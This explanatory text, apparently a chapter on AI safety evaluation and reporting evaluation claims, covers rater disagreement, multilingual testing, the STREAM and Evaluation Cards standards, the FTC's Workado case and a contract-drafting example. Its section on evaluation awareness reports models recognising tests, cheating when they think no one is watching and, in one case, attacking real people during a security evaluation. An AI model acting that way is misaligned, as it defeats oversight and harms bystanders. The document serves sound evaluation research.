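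Kempermann and colleagues changed what one judge knew, but using different judges can also change the result, because people disagree about what is harmful. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to study this disagreement. Most safety datasets have too few ratings per item to compare groups of raters. In one part of DICES, more than 100 raters in the United States judged the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. In another, 60 to 70 raters in the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations.

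Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed 101,286 ratings of chatbot conversations in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. They found that ethnicity and gender had a strong combined effect on the ratings, especially among South Asian and East Asian women. An evaluator who compared ratings only by gender or only by ethnicity could miss this effect.

The pattern may not carry over to other kinds of content. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues had 630 people from 30 demographic groups rate about 1,000 AI-generated images. The groups disagreed about how severe the harm was, but not in the same ways as in earlier studies of text. Their ratings also differed substantially from those of experts trained to apply a safety policy.

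A majority vote hides differences between groups of raters. Suppose 80 raters come from group A and 20 from group B, and 25% of A and 70% of B consider an answer unsafe. Overall, 34 of the 100 raters object, so the answer counts as safe, although most of group B disagrees. With 50 raters from each group, 47.5% would object. An evaluator should report who the raters were and how each group voted. A higher rate of objection in one group doesn't prove that the answer is dangerous, since people can be wrong about medical risk, for example. But on questions such as whether a joke is degrading, the reactions of the people it targets are a large part of the evidence.

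Language affects both how safely a model answers and how reliably another model can judge those answers. In 2025, government AI institutes and their partners from several countries, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the kind of harm. The reliability of the language model they used as a judge also varied, so they had people review the answers too.

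A judge that recognises fewer unsafe answers in one language can make a model look safer in that language. If a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu, and the judge recognises 90% of the unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, the reported rates will be 9% for English and 6% for Telugu. Speakers of each language have to check a sample of the judge's decisions before anyone can compare the rates. A literal translation can also change how natural or threatening a request sounds, so the institutes recommended adapting prompts to the local culture.

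### The test as a setting

A safety test is also a setting, and models increasingly recognise when they are in one. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

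Published figures for this recognition measure different things. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often and disclosed this more often. Anthropic has also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which recognising a test affected a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts.

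| Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Cases in one test in which it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which suspicion of a test appeared to affect a choice | 43% |
| Opus 4.6 | Evaluations it correctly identified | 80% |
| Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed that it recognised a test | 2.3% |

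None of these figures shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting little about the direction or size of the effect.

Researchers can measure the effect by changing what a model believes about a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness decreased it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a similar result. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The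 author calls the work tentative, and chose this wording because it had seemed the most telling in previous tests.

But models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their decisions in comparable real situations. In each case, an agent working on a long task met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, and a correct description shifted them in the opposite direction from a wrong one. For instance, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning.

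Recognition of tests therefore makes good results less informative without showing which way they are wrong. If a model suspects a test in a share *q* of cases, its overall rate of bad behaviour is

r = q × r<sub>suspecting</sub> + (1 − q) × r<sub>unsuspecting</sub>

Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 cases, and behaves badly in two of those 960 and in none of the other 40. Its overall failure rate is only 0.2%, but just 40 cases show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With no failures in 40 cases, the true rate in such cases could still be as high as 7.2% (the one-sided 95% bound). The 40 cases may also differ from the rest in other ways, perhaps because their scenarios were more ordinary.

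The 96% figure, which comes from only one test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, means we can't treat that test as a sample of situations the model took to be real. It doesn't show that the model was hiding anything or that it behaves badly in ordinary use. A model can consider that it might be in a test, reject the idea, and act as it would have anyway.

Bad behaviour under test is harder to dismiss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5, during a security evaluation, attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend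 treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated can harm them.

Developers can also make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method that removes identifying details from real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model continue them. This makes the test harder for the model to recognise and the mix of cases more realistic. But past conversations contain few examples of new or rare uses, so developers still need some artificial scenarios. Comparing test results with behaviour after release, as Hsu and Arnesen did, can show how far to trust the tests.

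### Naming and testing the groups

Evaluators cannot test every kind of user. Even if each of Kempermann and colleagues' 14 factors had only two values, there would be 16,384 combinations. Evaluators can instead start with how harm could happen, and ask who is least likely to notice a mistake, who would lose most from it, and whose language or needs the developers may have overlooked. Kempermann and colleagues recommend prioritizing highly vulnerable people in high-stakes situations.

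Suppose the vendor of the contract-drafting assistant also wants to sell it outside the law firm. The vendor measures the share of contracts that still have a serious defect when the client signs them, and uses the firm's limit of 3%. The figures are hypothetical.

| Users | Share of all contracts | Contracts tested | With a serious defect | Rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
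| Solicitors who check every draft | 80% | 300 | 3 | 1% | 2.6% |
| Shop owners who write in English and sign unread | 12% | 300 | 24 | 8% | 11% |
| Shop owners who write in Polish and sign unread | 3% | 100 | 12 | 12% | 19% |
| Charities | 5% | 0 | | Unknown | |

The average for the tested groups, weighted by use, is 2.2%, which is within the limit, but the worst rate is 12%, four times the limit. If the vendor published only the average, the solicitors' results would hide the risk to everyone who signs without checking. The vendor has to sample each group separately to find this risk, because a random sample of 1,000 contracts would include only about 30 from the Polish-speaking shop owners.

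The worst group's result can also mislead, because some group will come last by chance even when all have the same true defect rate. If ten groups of 100 contracts each had a true defect rate of 5%, the worst would typically show 8% or 9%. The vendor should retest the worst group on new cases before concluding that it is different. It should also publish the number of contracts in each group alongside the defect rate, so that readers can judge how much of the difference could be due to chance.

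A group with a high rate of serious defects may still be better off with the system. The English-speaking shop owners' 8% exceeds the firm's 3% limit, but owners who fill in a free template end up with a serious defect 40% of the time. The vendor could offer them the assistant with a clear warning and a cheap legal check, then test whether the check works. It should not tell them that the product meets the 3% limit.

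With these results, the vendor could support this claim: "In tests on 300 non-disclosure agreements, 1% had a serious defect after a solicitor checked the draft. The rate was 8% for shop owners who signed the draft without reading it, and 12% for those who also wrote their requests in Polish. We have not tested the assistant with charities." A charity that reads the last sentence knows to ask for a trial before relying on the assistant.

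## Reporting the claim to different readers

People read a claim in order to decide something, so a report that suits one reader can leave out what another needs.

### What each reader has to decide

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. All three groups used scores to compare models, but they disagreed about whether a better score was enough. In academia it usually was, and one interviewee said papers that don't beat the benchmark won't get published. Product teams would stop or debug a model because of a poor score, but rarely launched one because of a good score. A policy researcher needed to know what a model can do in absolute terms rather than how it ranks against others.

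One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor guide to which of two people is healthier. The interviews took place in September 2024 and nearly all the interviewees were men, so the interviews are better evidence of which kinds of need exist than of how common each is.

More recent interviews support this. For *EVALUATION CARDS*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff between February and April 2026. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted enough detail to rerun a test. Every policy interviewee wanted to know who had reported a score and said that policy staff have little time to piece together technical details.

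A phrase such as "expert level" can therefore mean something different to each reader. The readings in this table are inferences from the decisions people face, not survey results.

| Reader | Decision | What "expert level" may suggest | What the claim has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the new model is an improvement | It beat the human baseline on a benchmark | The baseline score and the test settings |
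| Buyer | Whether to use it for particular work | It can replace our own specialists | The tasks, the experts' experience, and the error rate after normal checks |
| Regulator | Whether to require safeguards | It gives a novice an expert's abilities | The absolute risk, who bears it, and what nobody has tested |
| General public | Whether to rely on an answer | It is as dependable as the professional I would otherwise ask | Whether a professional still needs to check |

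### The same present, different futures

Readers also bring their own expectations about where AI is heading. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, according to a Korean summary of the results, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). They differed widely on what comes next. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

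If a random employee from the first group wrote a claim for a random reader from the second, there would be a 56% chance (0.91 × 0.61) that the writer expected such a discovery and the reader did not. The writer could then consider a phrase like "an early step towards automated science" modest while the reader considered it hype, even if they agreed about every current test result.

Part of the gap seems to come from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but 26% of the public said that AI cuts the time they spend on a well-suited task to a quarter or less. The staff thought, on average, that AI could do 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed members of the public said 28%. These two figures don't show that either group is wrong, because people at an AI company do different jobs from the public. The staff also all work for one developer, so their answers may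 not represent staff at others.

Writers can avoid some of this confusion by giving the test result and the forecast in separate sentences, each with a date. Both groups understand "solved 60% of the problems in September 2026" in much the same way, but each may read its own forecast into "approaching expert level".

### STREAM, item by item

Two recent standards set out what a fuller report should contain. The first, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, dates from August 2025 and covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups and draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

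| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The ability and threat each test concerns; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and marking | 9 | The number and format of questions; who wrote and checked the answers; who or what marked the responses, how, and with what agreement |
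| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | 3 | The version tested; the safeguards switched on; the prompts, tools, attempts and computing limits |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human results and how testers obtained them, or a substitute and the reason for it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; what results would have changed it; expected near-term progress; the time staff had to study the results before release; any disagreements |

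A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of the 28 criteria. It counts as detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets all of them. The required information has to appear in the report itself, so a human baseline in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count if the developer leaves it out of the report.

Besides describing the people, a developer with a human baseline has to report their scores with a measure of uncertainty, explain any difference between their test and the model's, and give the time limit and the resources they could use. For full credit, it also has to report how it motivated them and how long they actually spent on a typical question. These details matter for safety claims because a badly run human test produces a low baseline, which makes the model look better in an advertisement but exaggerates the danger in a risk assessment.

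A developer without a human baseline has to explain why. Acceptable reasons include that a human test would be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, or that it would be uninformative, for instance because earlier models already score far above experts. The developer must then offer another point of comparison. If its model is well behind the leading ones, the developer can compare it with a stronger model. The developer can also ask a group of experts which scores would worry them. In STREAM's invented example, eight biosecurity experts agree that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher highly concerning. STREAM warns against relying on other models as the baseline, because that baseline can keep rising.

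Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but no single report came close to that total. For its best-documented test, o3's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Claude 4's met 11 of 23 and Gemini's met 5 of 19. None of the three gave a sample question, provided full details of elicitation, or specified concrete results that would have changed its conclusion.

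Gemini's report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. A reader of the original chart could see progress but not that the model had reached expert scores. Reed and colleagues point out that even the improved chart is flawed, because on one test the experts had to find every correct option while the model had to pick only one.

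A test's format can hide progress. In o3's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the pick-one version of a virology test. On the harder version, which the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, and some of their scoring was a matter of judgement, although they invited the companies to object. The three reports came out before the standard, so they can't show whether anyone has adopted it. Like STREAM, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing one redacted sample question and describing the people who took part in a study.

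### Evaluation Cards

STREAM gives developers a form to fill in. Ghosh and colleagues doubt that many will, because few people used earlier forms of this kind. Their Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, instead collect what is already public about a result and show readers what is missing.

The framework behind the cards draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers and follows an evaluation through five stages:

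- **Design:** what the test is for, what it measures, and why its tasks are a valid measure.
- **Before the run:** the protocol, the scoring rules, any pilot, and precautions against models having seen the questions.
- **The run:** the logs and settings, and any changes along the way.
- **Later life:** who can get the data, and who maintains the test.
- **Publication:** the results, with enough detail for others to repeat them.

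The cards have 28 fields and cover only the parts of this that can be found in published documents. They also trace each score to its exact source. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of a test called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

Each card then answers four questions. By June 2026 Ghosh and colleagues had applied them to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

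| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Could someone else run the test again? | 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting |
| Is there enough documentation to interpret the score? | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the fields |
| Who reported it? | Only one party had reported 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark |
| Do different reports agree? | Where organisations reported the same measure, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than the 5% threshold |

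The second figure, a median of 10.7% (3 fields out of 28), makes documentation look worse than it probably is. Most of the fields come from automatically written descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% on documentation and the rest 11%. The median therefore mostly reflects how many benchmarks still lack an automatic description, rather than how little their makers wrote.

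Some of the disagreement in the last row may also be false, because the software may sometimes compare scores from different tests. In a check of 200 benchmark names, it matched only 77.4% to the right benchmark. The missing settings are harder to dismiss, although some may appear in documents that the collection does not include.

Readers can choose between two views of the same card. One shows researchers which settings are missing, while the other is a summary that reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards are weaker than STREAM on human comparisons. Their closest field is for the results of "established models or baselines", so a card could be complete without any information about the people a model is said to have outperformed.

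Adoption of the cards is at an early stage. Ghosh and colleagues describe work to build them into Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models, and ongoing talks with government AI institutes. One field depends on developers to report whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, and it was empty throughout the collection in June 2026.

### How a reasonable reader would take it

A company that advertises in the United States is also subject to a ban on deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point likely to affect their choices. If an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If reasonable readers could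 understand an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, little better than tossing a coin. At that rate, the tool would misjudge about 94 of 200 such texts, rather than the 4 or so a customer would expect from the advertisement.

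The dispute was largely about which kinds of text the accuracy claim covered. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. A customer checking blog posts would reasonably take "98% accurate" to cover them. If Workado had advertised the same number to universities for student essays, refuting it would take different evidence.

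The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The order bars the company from making claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado must also notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

The contract vendor's slogan, "Our assistant drafts contracts better than a lawyer," would be risky under this test. A shop owner could reasonably take "contracts" to include leases and "a lawyer" to mean a local lawyer with twenty years' experience. A footnote limiting the claim to non-disclosure agreements might not help, because the FTC warns in its statement that accurate text may not correct a false headline if reasonable people read only the headline. Lawyers would read the slogan with more knowledge. For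 the legal research tools sold as free of hallucination, the test would be what a reasonable lawyer understood that phrase to mean.

### One claim for three readers

The vendor has enough evidence for an honest claim to each audience. Suppose that it ran all its tests in September 2026 and expects to supply 10,000 contracts a year. A law firm thinking of buying the assistant could read this:

> In September 2026 we tested our assistant on one law firm's requests for mutual non-disclosure agreements under English law. Of its drafts for 200 requests, 92% had no serious defect. Twelve solicitors, one to three years after qualifying, drafted agreements for another 200 requests, with an hour per draft and the same clause library, and 88% had no serious defect. The difference could be due to chance. When both worked as they normally would, the figures were 96% for the solicitors and 94% for the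 assistant. Two senior lawyers marked the drafts without knowing who wrote them. In a separate test, 1% of 300 contracts still had a serious defect after a solicitor checked the assistant's draft. We have not tested other kinds of contract. These results expire in March 2027, or sooner if we change the model, prompt or clause library.

All seven fields of the claim record are there, because a change in any of them could change the firm's decision. A regulator has to think about everyone who might sign a bad contract:

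> Our assistant drafts mutual non-disclosure agreements under English law for solicitors, shop owners and charities. In our tests in September 2026, 1% of 300 contracts had a serious defect when a solicitor checked the draft (95% upper bound 2.6%). The rate was 8% of 300 when shop owners signed the draft without reading it (upper bound 11%), and 12% of 100 when they also wrote their requests in Polish (upper bound 19%). Among shop owners who use a free template instead, 40% end up with a seriously defective contract. At 10,000 contracts a year, we expect about 212 with a serious defect, 132 of them signed by shop owners. This estimate excludes 500 contracts for charities, because we have not tested the assistant with them. We will repeat the tests whenever we change the model, prompt or clause library.

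This version drops the comparison with junior solicitors because the regulator isn't choosing whom to hire. It keeps the comparison with the free template because shop owners might go back to it if the regulator banned the assistant. Unlike the percentages, the total also shows that shop owners would have 62% of the expected defects, though they sign only 15% of the contracts.

A newspaper reader needs much less:

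> An AI tool drafted confidentiality agreements about as well as junior solicitors at one law firm, according to tests by the company that sells it. About one in 12 of the agreements that shop owners signed without reading had a serious mistake, compared with one in 100 of those that a solicitor checked first. The company has not tested the tool on other contracts, such as leases.

This version omits the clause library, the marking and the expiry date because these details would not change what a shop owner should do. It keeps the fact that the seller ran the tests. A Polish-language newspaper should add that the rate for requests in Polish was about one in eight. Many people will read only the headline, so it should give the most useful point, such as "AI contract tool still needs a lawyer's check".

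### Objections to full reporting

Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with policy staff made clear that many people will never read a full report. But a short claim can rest on a long report, as the newspaper version does, and a few specialists can check the report for everyone else. One interviewee described the time saved by the cards as "huge". That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks and have yet to test systematically how well people understand the cards. Developers may also have less to write than they expect, since STREAM found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria.

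A more serious worry is that details of a test could help developers train for it, or help an attacker. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that publishing questions and publishing procedures have opposite effects on a benchmark's validity. In their model, a question's power to separate the best models is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and φ is largest when the two are equal. The exposure z runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers can fully prepare for. Publishing a question raises z and can make the question worthless, but describing who wrote the questions and how the answers were marked helps outsiders judge the test. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping questions secret and replacing them regularly, with open procedures and independent oversight.

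Under this model, publishing a single sample question weakens a test only slightly. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them. If all 33 were equally informative, publishing one would lose about 3% of the test's power, or somewhat more if it also revealed the style of the others. Reed and colleagues suggest hiding dangerous details, such as the name of a pathogen. If the question would still reveal too much, STREAM lets a developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but that is better than having only the developer's word.

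Full reports can also make selective disclosure look respectable. Suppose the vendor had tested five kinds of contract and published only the best result. It could fill in every field of the claim record truthfully, and no reader would know about the other four. Ghosh and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when the score measures only the documentation. STREAM has the same limit and acknowledges that a report can meet its standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed.

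The best remedy is for developers to register, before testing, which tests they will run and which results would change their conclusions. An outsider can then compare the plan with the report and ask about anything missing. STREAM gives full credit on this point only to developers who state whether they registered their interpretation in advance. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but in June 2026 the field was empty for every benchmark in the collection.
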